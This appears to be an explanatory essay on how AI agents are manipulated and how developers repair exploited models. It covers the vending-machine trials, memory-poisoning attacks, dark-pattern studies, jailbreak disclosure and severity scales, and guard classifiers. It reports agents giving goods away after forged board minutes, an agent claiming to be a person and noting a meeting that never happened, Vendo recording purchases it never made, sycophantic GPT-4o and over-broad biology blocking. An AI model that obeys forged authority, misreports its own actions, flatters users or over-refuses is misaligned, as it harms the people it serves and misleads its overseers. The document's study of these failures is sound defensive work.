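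The agent did resist some kinds of pressure. Staff tried to misuse it as soon as they had access, and it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. The difference probably arises because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests but put much less effort into teaching them to refuse requests for discounts.

Its notes were not always true, either. An agent that relies on notes to learn from experience can be misled by a record of something that never happened. At the end of March 2025, the agent became confused, claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke.

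In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the operators added the newer models and the "CEO" agent. They also gave the shopkeeper a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a tool for setting reminders, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. The inventory system now always displayed what the shopkeeper had paid for each item. This last change helps make up for poor memory, because an agent that can see the cost of a tungsten cube doesn't need to remember having sold one at a loss. Anthropic makes a similar point about checklists and procedures, which it compares to an institution's memory.

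Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, so the operators could use instructions to teach the agent a lesson it hadn't reliably learned for itself. But the staff's new tricks worked. One engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

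The harder test took place at the Wall Street Journal, which agreed in mid-November 2025 to host a machine in its newsroom. The columnist Joanna Stern described it in an account republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one. It followed its rules strictly while a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but began to give in after nearly 70 journalists joined. The reporter Katherine Long spent hours trying to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages, it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

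After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent. For a while the new version refused to lower prices or take special orders. Then Long returned with a forged document about the company's legal status and fake minutes in which the board suspended the CEO agent's powers and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the decision and accepted it, and everything was free again.

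Long had learned what the agent would resist and came back with a better story, while the newer model had not been trained on what happened to the older one. This seems to be a case where the attacker improves and the target doesn't. It also shows the danger of a long session. Over 140 messages, the agent had plenty of evidence that Long was trying to manipulate it, but it still eventually gave in. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window may have filled up, causing the agent to lose track of its goals and rules, but they did not establish that this was the cause.

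The newsroom test has no human comparison. A new shop assistant facing 70 journalists, forged minutes and a boss who accepted them might also have given things away, but would probably have stopped in less than three weeks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, said the model had fewer safeguards than the Claude models the public uses.

Later agents from Andon Labs have done better in some respects. In 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested one called Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a letter on hotel letterhead, forged by an editor using Claude, that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as official.

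The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, described the test as an attempt to get illegal goods, and even the first shopkeeper had refused sensitive orders, so the result is hard to compare with the forged minutes that had worked on the earlier agent some months before. A forged letter asking for free snacks would be a fairer comparison. Vendo also kept poor records. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made.

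Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was running so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he now doubts people could do much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no figures on how often customers still trick it.

### Notes that outlast the session

Notes help an agent only if it checks them at the right time. Luna, another Andon Labs agent, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages a shop in San Francisco. It wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna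 then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

A defence against a trick could fail in the same way, though nobody was trying to trick Luna. An agent might have a good note about customers who invent promises but not retrieve it when another such customer writes.

Current products have several forms of external memory. Chat assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Agents can save files of instructions, including reusable descriptions of how to do a task, and search documents for passages that seem relevant. In the earlier formula, the next session starts with a larger c, which contains the operator's instructions and whatever the software has retrieved. Because the memory is ordinary text, people can read it and delete bad entries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with a harmful pattern in the weights,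 which nobody knows how to remove reliably.

Several recent methods try to store lessons as well as facts. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), an agent extracts general strategies from its successes and failures and saves them in a memory for later tasks. In the experiments, the memory consistently improved performance and reduced the time agents spent on unnecessary exploration. It worked especially well when the agent made several varied attempts at a task, because the contrast between good and bad attempts produced more useful lessons.

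*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) also changes what the model reads and leaves its weights alone. The system repeatedly attempts tasks, reflects on the attempts, and organizes the lessons into a context for later use. Its experiments used standard public test tasks. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also improves the procedure for writing the context over time. It reached higher accuracy on its training tasks than *Agentic Context Engineering*, with 4.8 times fewer practice runs.

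The contexts that this newer method produced ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the task. At the upper end, the model would have to process a long text before the customer's first message, and the problems of long contexts could return. Performance also fell less than with earlier methods when contexts were transferred from stronger models to weaker ones. This suggests that lessons stored as text could survive a change of model, since a developer who replaces the weights can give the old model's notes to the new one.

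None of these three studies reports resistance to manipulation as a main result. They are good evidence that an agent with frozen weights can get better at tasks from one attempt to the next, but that doesn't mean it can also get harder to fool. A method that learns from successes and failures has to tell them apart, and a con is designed to make a failure look like a success. An agent talked into giving a customer 30% off might record a completed sale and a satisfied buyer, and save discounting as a strategy to repeat.

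*Bad Memory* (2026) comes closest to testing resistance. It studied attacks on agents that keep rules and knowledge in files between sessions, using two agent systems and four models, and followed each attack over several sessions in an isolated workspace. The attacks aimed to make the agents leak login details, use tools without permission or favour a particular brand. All the systems remained vulnerable to attacks with more than one of these aims, though success rates varied widely between models and between sequences of attacks.

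The attacks targeted the agents' memory files, which is a separate danger from forgetting, but the agents' responses also show what they retained. Some agents deleted the attacker's text or wrote new security rules into their own files, much as the shop worker resolves to watch for the next customer who swaps banknotes. Others refused the malicious instruction but left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might obey it. Some moved risky instructions into a more trusted part of their files.

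*Bad Memory* describes the new security rules as case studies, which show that an agent can write itself a warning but not how often such warnings work. To measure that, researchers could trick an agent, let it write any notes it chooses, and then try the same trick in a new session on both that agent and an identical one whose notes they had erased. They would also need to vary whether the agent finds out that it was tricked, because an agent that never finds out has nothing to write down, however good its memory is.

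## People and AI agents tested on the same deceptive websites

A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a flower website might tick the premium shipping option in advance, so that a shopper pays for it without noticing. Other examples are a countdown timer for an offer that never ends and a consent question with a confusing double negative.

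Dark patterns allow a direct comparison between people and AI agents because researchers can give both the same page and the same task, and record which button each clicks. A con artist on the telephone, by contrast, adapts to whoever answers. Three studies have compared people and agents using dark patterns, and the results of the two largest conflict.

### Two studies with different answers

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) uses a browser extension to insert dark patterns into live websites. It has 123 insertions of nine types across 55 consumer sites, and 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza or booking a bus, that expose the user to them. The 29 human participants (median age 25) each did between 10 and 20 tasks, believing the study was about online shopping. Afterwards, 25 of them said they thought the patterns came from the websites.

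People avoided 67.5% of the deceptive patterns. The best of five agents, which ran on GPT-5, avoided 68.3%, and the others avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. A statistical test found no significant overall difference between people and agents (p = 0.18). With roughly 300 scored responses for each, the test could easily have missed a gap of 5 percentage points but was very unlikely to miss one of 30.

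In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) did find a gap of that size. They built 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Among 200 people recruited online, the dark patterns worked in 31.0% of attempts on the artificial sites and 33.4% on the real ones. Across six AI agents, they worked in 59.6–78.5% of attempts on the artificial sites and 55.0–71.4% on the real ones. The paper's summary gives a figure of over 70% for agents, but only one agent exceeded 70% on the real sites.

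On versions of the artificial sites without dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of its tasks and none took the unwanted action, so the dark patterns caused the problems agents had on the versions with them.

People did about equally well in both studies, since avoiding 67.5% of patterns means 32.5% of them worked. But the patterns worked on agents in 32–38% of cases in one study and 55–79% in the other.

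### Why the results differ

The scoring rules differ, but that doesn't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues left out cases in which an agent never responded to the dark pattern. These cases made up 6.4% to 12.8% of an agent's tasks. Even if the pattern had worked in all of them, no agent's rate would have exceeded 45%.

The choice of agents may explain some of the difference between the studies. Cuvin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a simple program that shows the model a labelled screenshot and carries out its clicks. The patterns worked on GPT-5 in 70.8% of attempts on the artificial sites. In the other study, the figure was 31.7%, but GPT-5 ran in Browser Use, a more developed program that also gives the model elements of the page's code. The agent that did best in Cuvin and colleagues' study also used Browser Use, though with a different model.

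Both studies tested Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and a similar agent from OpenAI. In an appendix, Cuvin and colleagues report that the patterns worked on these agents in 46.6% and 41.7% of 60 tasks, not far above the 37.6% and 36.3% in the other study. But the agents failed to finish 27.6% and 38.3% of these runs. If no pattern worked in the unfinished runs, excluding them would raise the figures to about 64% and 68%. So the agents probably did worse on these tasks than in the other study, although 60 tasks is a small sample.

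That leaves the patterns and tasks themselves. The table shows how often several types worked.

| Study | Type of dark pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fake social proof | 9% | 6–7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Trick wording | 53% | 48–66% |
| Guo and colleagues | Preselected options | 56% | 63–87% |
| Guo and colleagues | Hidden information | 82% | 85–92% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Social proof | 18% | 60–94% |
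| Cuvin and colleagues | Urgency | 23% | 50–88% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Obstruction | 44% | 86–100% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Sneaking (such as unrequested extras) | 55% | 50–86% |

In both studies, people and agents often missed things that a website quietly added or hid. The studies' results differ most on social proof (claims about what other customers do), which almost never worked on agents in the first study but usually worked in the second.

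A likely reason is that the tasks differ in whether the agent has to weigh the claim. In Guo and colleagues' example, the claim promotes a free trial next to a "No, thanks" button, so an agent sent to buy something else can decline without considering whether the claim is true. Cuvin and colleagues included more open-ended tasks, such as buying the best air fryer, in which the agent has to compare products and the page's claims are part of its evidence.

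One agent in the study chose an air fryer because its price had supposedly fallen from $1,669.99 to $882.90, although the alternative also cost $882.90. This counted as a success for the dark pattern, but the user may not have lost anything. Buying the promoted product is a milder failure than buying insurance the user didn't ask for, and a study that includes many such choices may make agents look worse.

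The way Cuvin and colleagues made their artificial sites could also have favoured traps that work on agents. They had a language model write the patterns and used an agent's attempt at each task to make the next version harder. But they did this only once, to avoid fitting the traps to the agents, and the high rates on copies of real sites suggest that this method wasn't the main cause.

The first study also shows that agents with the same weights can have different weaknesses. Pop-up advertisements worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in about 7% of cases when it ran in Browser Use and 34% when it ran in Anthropic's own software, which showed it only screenshots. Browser Use marked the pop-up's faint close button for the model. Advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons worked more often in Browser Use (53%) than with screenshots alone (16%). In some of these cases, Browser Use had drawn a box around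 the fake button that left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. Each figure is based on only about 30 tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons. Still, an attacker who finds a trap that works on one product cannot assume that it will work on another that uses the same model.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues also report that dark patterns work better on more capable models. They tested four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The share of attempts in which the pattern worked rose from about 44% for the smallest model (3 billion weights) to 74% for the largest (72 billion).

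This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that gets lost on a website may never reach the trap. The smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in at least 44% of its attempts it neither completed the task nor fell for the trap. In the remaining attempts, the trap worked at least 79% of the time, so the smallest model may have been as easy to fool as the largest. *Before Acting, Change the State*, a later study of defences published in 2026, avoids this problem by counting an attempt as safe only if the agent completes the task and avoids the trap.

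The evidence on reasoning is better. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can limit its length. When Cuvin and colleagues raised the limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2,048 tokens to 16,384, the deceptive patterns went from working in 57.7% of attempts to 71.2%. The share of completed tasks fell from 38.5% to 26.9%, so greater competence can't explain why the patterns worked more often. For OpenAI's o3, though, more reasoning made little difference.

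One pair of attempts suggests how more reasoning could make an agent easier to exploit. A pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it disappeared forever. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose another product. With the higher limit, it also closed the pop-up, but because the encounter stayed in its context, it later treated the pop-up as a possible clue to a worthwhile product and bought Air Fryer B.

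### Warnings and human supervision

A colleague can warn a shop worker about a trick before she encounters it. Cuvin and colleagues gave four agents a similar warning by adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to their instructions. The average share of attempts in which the patterns worked fell from 74.7% to 62.7%.

A more specific warning helped more. A second model is supposed to inspect the page and tell the agent which type of dark pattern it contains. This lowered the average to 46.1%, still higher than the 31.0% for people who had no warning. The result overstates how well the defense would work in practice, because the researchers always supplied the right warning instead of relying on a model to detect the pattern. The four models they tested as detectors correctly identified a pattern at some point in only 63–73% of tasks.

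An agent that recognises a trap may still fall for it. One agent correctly described a question about sharing personal data as a deceptive double negative, worked through the logic, and still gave the answer that shared the data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler case, in which two agents noticed that a website had already ticked a box for sharing information but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to touch it. One of them, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also saw an extra item in its shopping cart and went on to the checkout anyway, whereas 70% of the people who faced that trap noticed the item and corrected the order.

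Tang and colleagues built mock websites for 16 types of dark pattern and tested six agents on them. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided ten of the 16. OpenAI's Operator avoided eleven and asked the user for confirmation on the other five.

Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight by watching a recording of it at work. As supervisors, they could let the recording run, which counted as approval, or skip the task. Averaged over the 16 types, people avoided 72% of the patterns when working alone and 85% when supervising. The gain was largest for harmful default settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

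Some of that gain may come from Operator itself, which was good at avoiding traps without help. Supervisors also avoided dark patterns by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protects the user but leaves the shopping unfinished. They paid less attention to the page, too, and reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when people worked alone.

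When a website misled users into thinking they had to open an account, only 25% of people supervising Operator avoided the trap, compared with 40% of people working alone. About eleven people faced each type of deception in each condition, so this difference could easily be chance. Operator did stop to ask about opening an account, but one participant explained that some websites require one before you can post. Asking for permission protects an agent only if the person who answers recognizes the deception, and people used to opening accounts may approve another without much thought.

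### First encounters and repeated ones

All three studies mainly measure how often a trap works. None reports whether people or agents did better on later tasks than on earlier ones, so the studies provide little evidence about learning. Tang and colleagues varied the order of tasks between participants, which keeps practice from distorting the comparison but doesn't measure its effect. In the study by Guo and colleagues, each person was given 10 to 20 tasks in a row, so the recordings could show whether anyone became more careful, but the published analysis doesn't cover this.

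The participants thought they had learned from experience, though mostly before the study began. One told Guo and colleagues that she had become more cautious about preselected options over time. Another said that after years online, her instinct was to close anything that popped up, even if it was good for her. This resembles the habituation that makes people ignore security warnings. Closing pop-ups unread is a good defence against advertisements but little use against trick wording, which people have to read carefully to avoid.

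People did best when a website made the button for an unwanted option more prominent, and never chose the option merely for that reason. Guo and colleagues suggest that long exposure to this common design taught people to resist it. The result doesn't prove that they learned from experience, though, because the five agents avoided the same trick in 95–100% of cases without years of shopping. The agents' training may have included many descriptions of such designs, or they may have followed their instructions and ignored the button's appearance.

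Cuvin and colleagues did repeat each task for the agents, giving each agent ten separate attempts. They report averages over these attempts and note that an agent could behave differently on the same page from one attempt to the next. They don't report how many traps worked every time, sometimes or never. That breakdown would show how much an attacker gains by trying the same trap again on a model that has no memory of the first attempt. Like the phishing trial, which kept changing its emails, these studies don't test people on the same trap twice, which is when their memory should help most.

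The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how often dark patterns work on the latest agents. No published replication appears to compare people with models released in 2026. Research on agents alone has continued, and some of it now covers other kinds of deception. For example, *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gives agents the same task with either an accurate or a misleading chart to see whether the chart alone changes what they do.

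## How developers repair an exploited model

To stop its agents falling for a fake countdown timer, a developer first has to notice that the trick works and judge how serious it is. Then it has to gather or generate examples, train a defence on them, and check that the defence doesn't obstruct honest users. Repairs can take anywhere from hours to weeks to reach users.

### What a developer can change

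A developer can repair an exploited model by changing c or θ in the earlier formula for its replies, p(y | x, c; θ). Adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every context, changes c, while training the model further or restoring an older version changes θ. Without changing either, the developer can add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens the user's message x or the reply y and blocks what it classifies as harmful. If nothing else is ready, the developer can switch the model off.

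In April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt and an older set of weights to repair GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then ran on, after an update had made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nobody had attacked the model, so this was a fault and not an exploit in the strict sense. But Schneier and Raghavan say that eagerness to please is one of the weaknesses that make models easy to manipulate, and a developer can repair it with the same tools used to repair an exploited model.

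OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, staff monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April. The repair took about two days from when OpenAI recognised the fault.

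OpenAI could roll back this fast because it still had the old weights and knew how they behaved. But a rollback also discards any improvements from the update, and it can't remove a weakness that every earlier version shares.

OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The results of its automated behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

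The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that pleases them but is bad for them. Ratings can also mislead a developer who uses them to look for exploits, since a customer who has talked a model into a discount will probably rate the conversation highly.

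### Finding the exploit

Developers learn of exploits from their own monitoring, from users' complaints and from outside researchers, some of whom they pay through bounty programmes. Monitoring during a conversation has to be fast enough not to delay the reply, but developers can also check the logs afterwards, using a larger model or a human reviewer.

Some exploits are much easier to spot in the logs than others. If a reviewer finds that a model gave instructions for making a weapon, they know that the safeguards failed. But suppose a shop's AI assistant gave a customer 30% off after he said that the manager had promised it. The transcript doesn't show whether he lied, so the reviewer would need to ask the manager or check the shop's records.

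Although the model retains nothing between sessions, a provider can also use logs to link an attacker's attempts to one account, then restrict or close it. For the trick that works in 5% of sessions, closing the account after the tenth attempt would limit his chance of success to 40%, unless he opens another.

The person exploiting a model may not own the account he is using. A customer who lies to a shop's ordering assistant is using the shop's account with the developer, so closing it would punish the victim. The shop would have to keep its own record of what each customer has tried, which it can do only if it can tell customers apart.

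Outside researchers often have no safe way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for doing so. Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

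Users of Google's AI products could press a thumbs-down button and label a reply unsafe, but the form had no space to describe the method used to get the reply, and Google didn't acknowledge the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and included screenshots of the model's replies. He received only an automated response.

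The non-disclosure agreements can also leave other companies' models vulnerable. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher who has reported one to OpenAI may also tell Anthropic. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 avoids this problem because anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement and may send the same report to other developers. The programme does not pay for reports.

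Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a professional interest in the subject. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They also say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which would make detection and reporting the weakest part of the procedure.

### Judging how serious it is

A developer with several open reports of exploits has to decide which to address first. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went out of service worldwide because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was.

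Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and how the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

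The bypass got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested whether this gave an attacker anything new. It says that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. It therefore classed the bypass as minor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government and others had no agreed scale to check it against.

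In July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores points for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero overall. Otherwise, the total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may then raise the level, for example if the developer expects a fix to take a long time, but they may not lower it.

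The draft gives the example of a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if the model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar framework in November 2026. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3. The table shows what 0 and 3 mean for each score, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

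| What the score measures | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Close to the abilities of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

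The top two scores measure severity and the bottom two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other scores can move the rating. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the purpose is to help organisations identify the most serious vulnerabilities and fix those first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

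If Anthropic's tests were right, the Fable 5 bypass would score zero or close to zero for capability gain, even though the government responded drastically. A shared scale would at least have given Anthropic and the government the same questions to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a common scale, but they want a third party to do the grading because developers who grade their own failures have a reason to be lenient.

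The framework also covers only cyberattacks. Someone who talks a shopkeeping agent into giving away a tungsten cube gains no ability to attack computers, so the scale doesn't cover this trick. The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies. But a developer that uses such ratings to decide what to fix first may leave small frauds until last, and the businesses that lose money to them would then have to find their own fixes.

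### Turning one example into a thousand

A developer with one transcript of a working exploit could block that exact text within minutes, but an attacker would only have to change a few words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to block a whole family of attacks after seeing one or a few examples. They suggested that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and repair quickly instead of trying to build a defence that never fails, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best static defences within hours of release.

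To test the idea, they built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark with six families of attack. One rewords a harmful request until the model complies, another writes it in a cipher, and a third approaches the subject gradually over many turns. Each family also has an altered version, such as a different cipher, to imitate an attacker who adapts a known trick. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o and two small open models, using harmful requests that differed from those in the examples given to the defences.

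All the defences relied on generated examples. A language model read an observed attack, summarised how it worked, and then wrote a new attack in the same style with a different harmful goal. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each family. They then compared five ways of using the results:

- train a guard classifier on the real and generated attacks and on ordinary user queries
- put the five most similar known attacks into the guard's context each time it checks a message
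- have a language model write text-matching rules that catch the attacks
- train a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the messages
- have a language model write a protective instruction to add to the end of each user's message.

The trained guard did best. After one example from each family, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same type more than 240-fold, and that of the altered versions more than 15-fold. If an attack had worked 48% of the time, a 240-fold cut would leave it working 0.2% of the time, and a 15-fold cut 3.2%. Text-matching rules cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones.

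Putting known attacks into the guard's context doesn't change any weights, so it is similar to pinning a warning beside a shop's till. This worked better against altered attacks than the text rules did, but not as well as training the guard.

Much of the trained guard's success came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained it on only the one observed example from each family, attacks still worked 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. With the full set of generated examples, the figure fell to about 1.3%. They had repeated the single examples to make both training sets the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples.

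A plausible explanation is that the generated examples vary the goal of an attack but keep its disguise roughly the same, so the disguise becomes the best clue. A single training example isn't enough to show whether the goal, the disguise or some accident of wording made the message an attack. The ordinary queries in the training set show which features also occur in harmless messages. A shop worker who hears about ten versions of the banknote swap, with different stories and sums, might similarly learn to pay attention to the customer's hands rather than the story.

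The trained guard also improved when a more capable model wrote the examples. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady. Generated examples helped the simpler classifier and the text rules less, roughly halving the rates of successful attacks against them.

The experiment leaves out some of the hardest parts of a repair. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful attack afterwards, and they used another language model as the judge. They didn't measure how long an organisation would take to notice an attack, approve a fix and deliver it. Their attackers also didn't see the repaired system and respond to it, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a fix withstands new attacks.

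The test also used requests for harmful content, which may be easier for a safeguard to recognise than a con. A request written in cipher stands out because ciphers are unusual, but honest customers also say "The manager promised me a discount." Training a safeguard on a thousand generated versions of that lie would help it recognise the claim, but not determine whether the claim is true.

Guard classifiers have since produced broadly encouraging results. According to Kumari, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and replies, reduced the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. This result measures a defence that was already in place, not a repair made after an attack. OpenAI is developing classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it writes and can stop a reply partway or block the use of a tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave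 reject Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. They argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

### The price in false alarms

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new guard classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the replies it misses may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the same figure, citing Anthropic. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extremely strong, but Anthropic published no figures from those tests.

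Anthropic also says that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Most guard classifiers involve this kind of trade-off. They score each message by how closely it resembles an attack and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks harmless messages more often.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of its blocks will be mistakes.

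Better training can improve the scores themselves, so the developer doesn't have to lower the threshold. Peng and colleagues set their trained guard's threshold to keep refusals of ordinary queries at about the original level, and refusals rose only minimally. This success may be partly due to their test, because the harmless queries came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations that they had used in training. The guard might have refused other kinds of questions more often.

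When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately accepted many false alarms by setting the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger than for any earlier model so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would reach only harmless material. When a classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable Claude model, so a false alarm usually leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

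When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost every biology query, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the classifier reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The classifier still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses compared with the old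 one, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from a more lenient boundary.

Launching with a broad block and narrowing it later let people use the model for other work in the meantime. Anthropic says the alternative would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A shop could similarly refuse every discount until the operator gives the model access to a list of genuine offers. Honest customers would lose their discounts until then, but checking the list would protect the model better than any attempt to judge whether a customer sounds truthful.

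### Hours, days and weeks

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its suspension, but the published accounts don't show how much of that time engineers needed and how much officials needed. Anthropic says it trained the classifier while working closely with the government, but doesn't say when the classifier was ready. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model.

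The approval also involved more than the classifier. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick listed promises Anthropic had made, such as working with the government on future releases and reporting malicious activity. On 26 June, four days before lifting the controls, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The dates therefore depended at least partly on official decisions, and the engineering may have taken much less than 19 days.

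The table sets this case beside the others.

| Change | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend access | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Same day as the government's order |
| Change the system prompt | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Within hours of recognising the fault |
| Restore older weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours |
| Train and approve a new guard classifier | Fable 5, June 2026 | Up to 19 days, including government review |
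| Reduce a classifier's false alarms | Fable 5 biology safeguards, August 2026 | Several weeks |

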